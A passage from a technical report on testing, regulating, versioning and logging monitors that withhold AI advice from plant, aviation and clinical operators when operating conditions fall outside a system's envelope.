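With no misses in 300 trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. After a single miss, testers need many more trials to support the same claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

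A plant with one upset a month would take about 25 years to produce 299 of them. If the gate has to recognise six kinds of bad state, and each needs a 1% bound on its miss rate, the total is 1,794 trials. Pooling the six would need fewer trials but could hide a high miss rate in one of them.

The trials also have to be independent. Images of the same runway are not, and neither are microscope images from the same slide. The 2,212 images in the runway test show only 79 runways. If a gate had missed none of the images, the formula would give a bound of 0.14% counting each image as a trial, but 3.7% counting each runway as one. The same problem arises when a plant simulator runs ten faults 30 times each with slightly different noise. In the worst case, those 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

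A test set also loses its value if developers use it to adjust the limits. They need fresh cases to check the adjusted gate.

### A test programme

Replaying recorded data is the easiest first step. It can reveal software errors, cases where the gate closes unnecessarily in normal operation, and differences between the declared operating envelope and the data. In the runway study, only 64% of the 12,212 original training images were within the envelope's limits on position and attitude. The envelope also required clear daylight and good weather, but the image records contained no weather data, so the position monitor could not check that condition. A test report should list any part of the envelope that no monitor measures.

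A recording cannot show what would have happened if an operator had followed different advice. *ADMITBench* distinguishes between replaying a fixed proposal, which should always get the same verdict, and rerunning a language model recommender, which may produce a different proposal. Testers need repeated runs to measure how much the model's proposals vary.

Recordings rarely contain enough faults, so testers next inject some. They can shift, freeze or delay a sensor reading, then do the same to a monitor's output. Switching a monitor off shows whether the gate fails the way its designers intended, open or closed. Cutting a shared power supply shows whether one event can disable both the recommender's data and the check on that data.

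In the runway study, researchers damaged images in five ways, at three strengths. Under the strongest defocus blur, the network was wrong on 62% of images and the novelty monitor rejected every image. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39%, but the monitor missed 85% of those errors. An average over all the damaged images would hide these missed errors. Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of, and artificial faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

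The third step is simulation with operators, which shows how they respond to advice, to the closed-gate message and to the loss of support. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes tests that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, so that researchers can count the failures it avoids and its unnecessary interventions. The simulated process has to keep running while the software prepares its advice, because otherwise the test can't show the effects of delay. In *OperAItor*, the process does not keep running during that time.

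These experiments need more people than developers may expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, each group must make about 430 independent decisions. If each operator makes 20 decisions, each group needs at least 22 operators, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Operators in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

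The fourth step, silent running, uses live data. The system records what it would have advised and when the gate would have closed, while staff work as usual without seeing the output. This gives realistic figures for coverage, false closures and delays, because live data include maintenance work, missing readings and ordinary sensor noise. Silent running cannot show how staff would use the advice, and it captures few rare events. A plant with one upset a month would have three in a three-month trial, and a gate that caught all three could still have a miss rate as high as 63%.

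A staged release gives the advice to a few users first, preferably in low-risk conditions and with the system limited to explanations or proposals. The developers should decide in advance which results would stop the release. If they choose at random which units or shifts start first, those still waiting form a comparison group, which the COMPOSER sepsis study lacked. A staged release can show whether outcomes improve in real work, but it is a poor way to measure errors in rare states. It also cannot show within a few months whether years of reliance will weaken operators' skills.

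### What rules and standards require

None of five prominent rules and standards specifically requires a system to withhold AI advice from a person when the operating state is unsuitable. Some require or recommend parts of such a gate.

| Text | Status | State gate for advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding law, not yet in application for high-risk systems | Not mentioned, though it could help with compliance |
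| EASA's AI concept paper | Guidance | Monitoring suggested |
| ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance for aircraft | Voluntary unless a regulator or contract adopts it | A monitor and switch required, but for aircraft functions, not advice |
| IEC 61511, on safety systems in process plants | Voluntary unless a regulator or contract adopts it | Not mentioned |
| US FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Guidance on a binding law | Not mentioned, though warnings about bad data are suggested |

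Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and resilience to faults in the system and its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. A state gate could contribute to both oversight and robustness, but developers may choose other means.

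The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Many advisory systems may not be subject to these duties. Under the Omnibus, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system intended solely for user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify. A tool that only suggests ways to relieve congestion on a power grid might therefore not count as high-risk, although a bad suggestion could contribute to a blackout. An AI monitor that a developer adds to prevent such harm might count as high-risk.

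The transitional rules could also discourage improvements. If one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type need not comply unless the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Adding a gate to an old adviser to make it safer could count as a significant change, and the owner might then have to bring the whole system into compliance.

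The Act affects aviation indirectly, because EU authorities must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write certain aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recommends in its own concept paper that developers define an operational design domain for the AI component, monitor whether inputs stay within it, and tell users when inputs fall outside it. This is the closest of the five to a state gate for advice, but the advice can stay on the screen after the warning.

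The paper's second issue covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. EASA (2026) took comments until August on a proposed third issue, which adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

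Defining the domain is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the AI component. For example, a developer has to turn "good weather", which is clear enough to a pilot, into conditions that a monitor can measure.

ASTM F3269 follows the same principle as the Simplex architecture. A developer who adopts it needs a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function that can take over from the complex function. This design suits an autopilot better than an adviser. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety, but that developers still need some confidence in the component they monitor.

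IEC 61511 requires a plant's safety instrumented systems to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that a fault in one does not compromise the other. It lets engineers credit a protection layer in the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Even that much credit would be hard to justify for a gate on AI advice, because blocking advice does not make the process safe. Adding a gate therefore does not justify weakening the plant's automatic shutdowns.

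US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its guidance, the FDA explains how it interprets these conditions and suggests that software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. A message such as "blood test out of date" would serve that purpose whether or not the system also withheld its advice.

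### Versions, changes and logs

Test results apply to one version of a system in one setting. That version includes the model, its instructions, the monitors, the thresholds, the messages and the list of sensors. *ADMITBench* recommends recording identifiers and *hashes*, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes, so that a reviewer can tell which version the testers examined. Plant engineers should also review the rules themselves, because a correctly recorded threshold can still be wrong.

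The amount of retesting after a change depends on which parts of the gate it affects. Hobbs and colleagues say one advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. A gate that closes when two pressure sensors disagree has the same advantage, but developers need to retest a gate that uses the model's confidence because a model update can make its threshold outdated. Even if the gate doesn't depend on the model, they have to recheck the advice after an update.

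For a small change, developers can replay stored cases, repeat the relevant fault injections and run the new version silently for a while. They should also repeat the simulation with operators if the change affects the messages, the system's authority or the way people use the advice. They should test changes to the plant in the same way. If engineers keep a list of which monitors use each sensor, they can see what to retest when a technician replaces a sensor.

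Some changes will still go wrong, so operators need to be able to restore the last validated version quickly. Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, tested such a procedure for AI-recommended changes to computer security settings. The software checked each change before and after making it, and restored the previous state if the change failed. A restoration had to finish within 60 seconds to count as reliable. Agbedo and Qu acknowledge that software can detect a missed deadline but cannot force a faulty external system to respond.

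Each log entry had seven fields: the time, the person or software responsible, the policy, the state before, the state after, a link to the evidence and the outcome. An advisory gate would also need to record the recommendation, the monitor readings, the message on the screen and what the user did next. It should record decisions to leave the gate open as well as closures and overrides, so that investigators can calculate error rates and look for missed closures.

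In 36 simulated scenarios, the governed procedure scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of record-keeping and recovery, compared with 0.72 for a scripted manual procedure. The scoring rules differed between the two, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In one scenario, the software refused a change and left no log entry, which may be the most useful result for gate designers. A gate with that defect would fail to record its own closures, so testers should check that every refusal in a fault-injection test appears in the log.

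The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems and generally requires organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. That is a short period for studying rare states. A plant with one upset a month would record only six in that time, so it has good reason to keep its logs of upsets for much longer. The European Union has also told the Commission to publish, by 2 September 2027, guidance on monitoring systems after their release, with a voluntary template.
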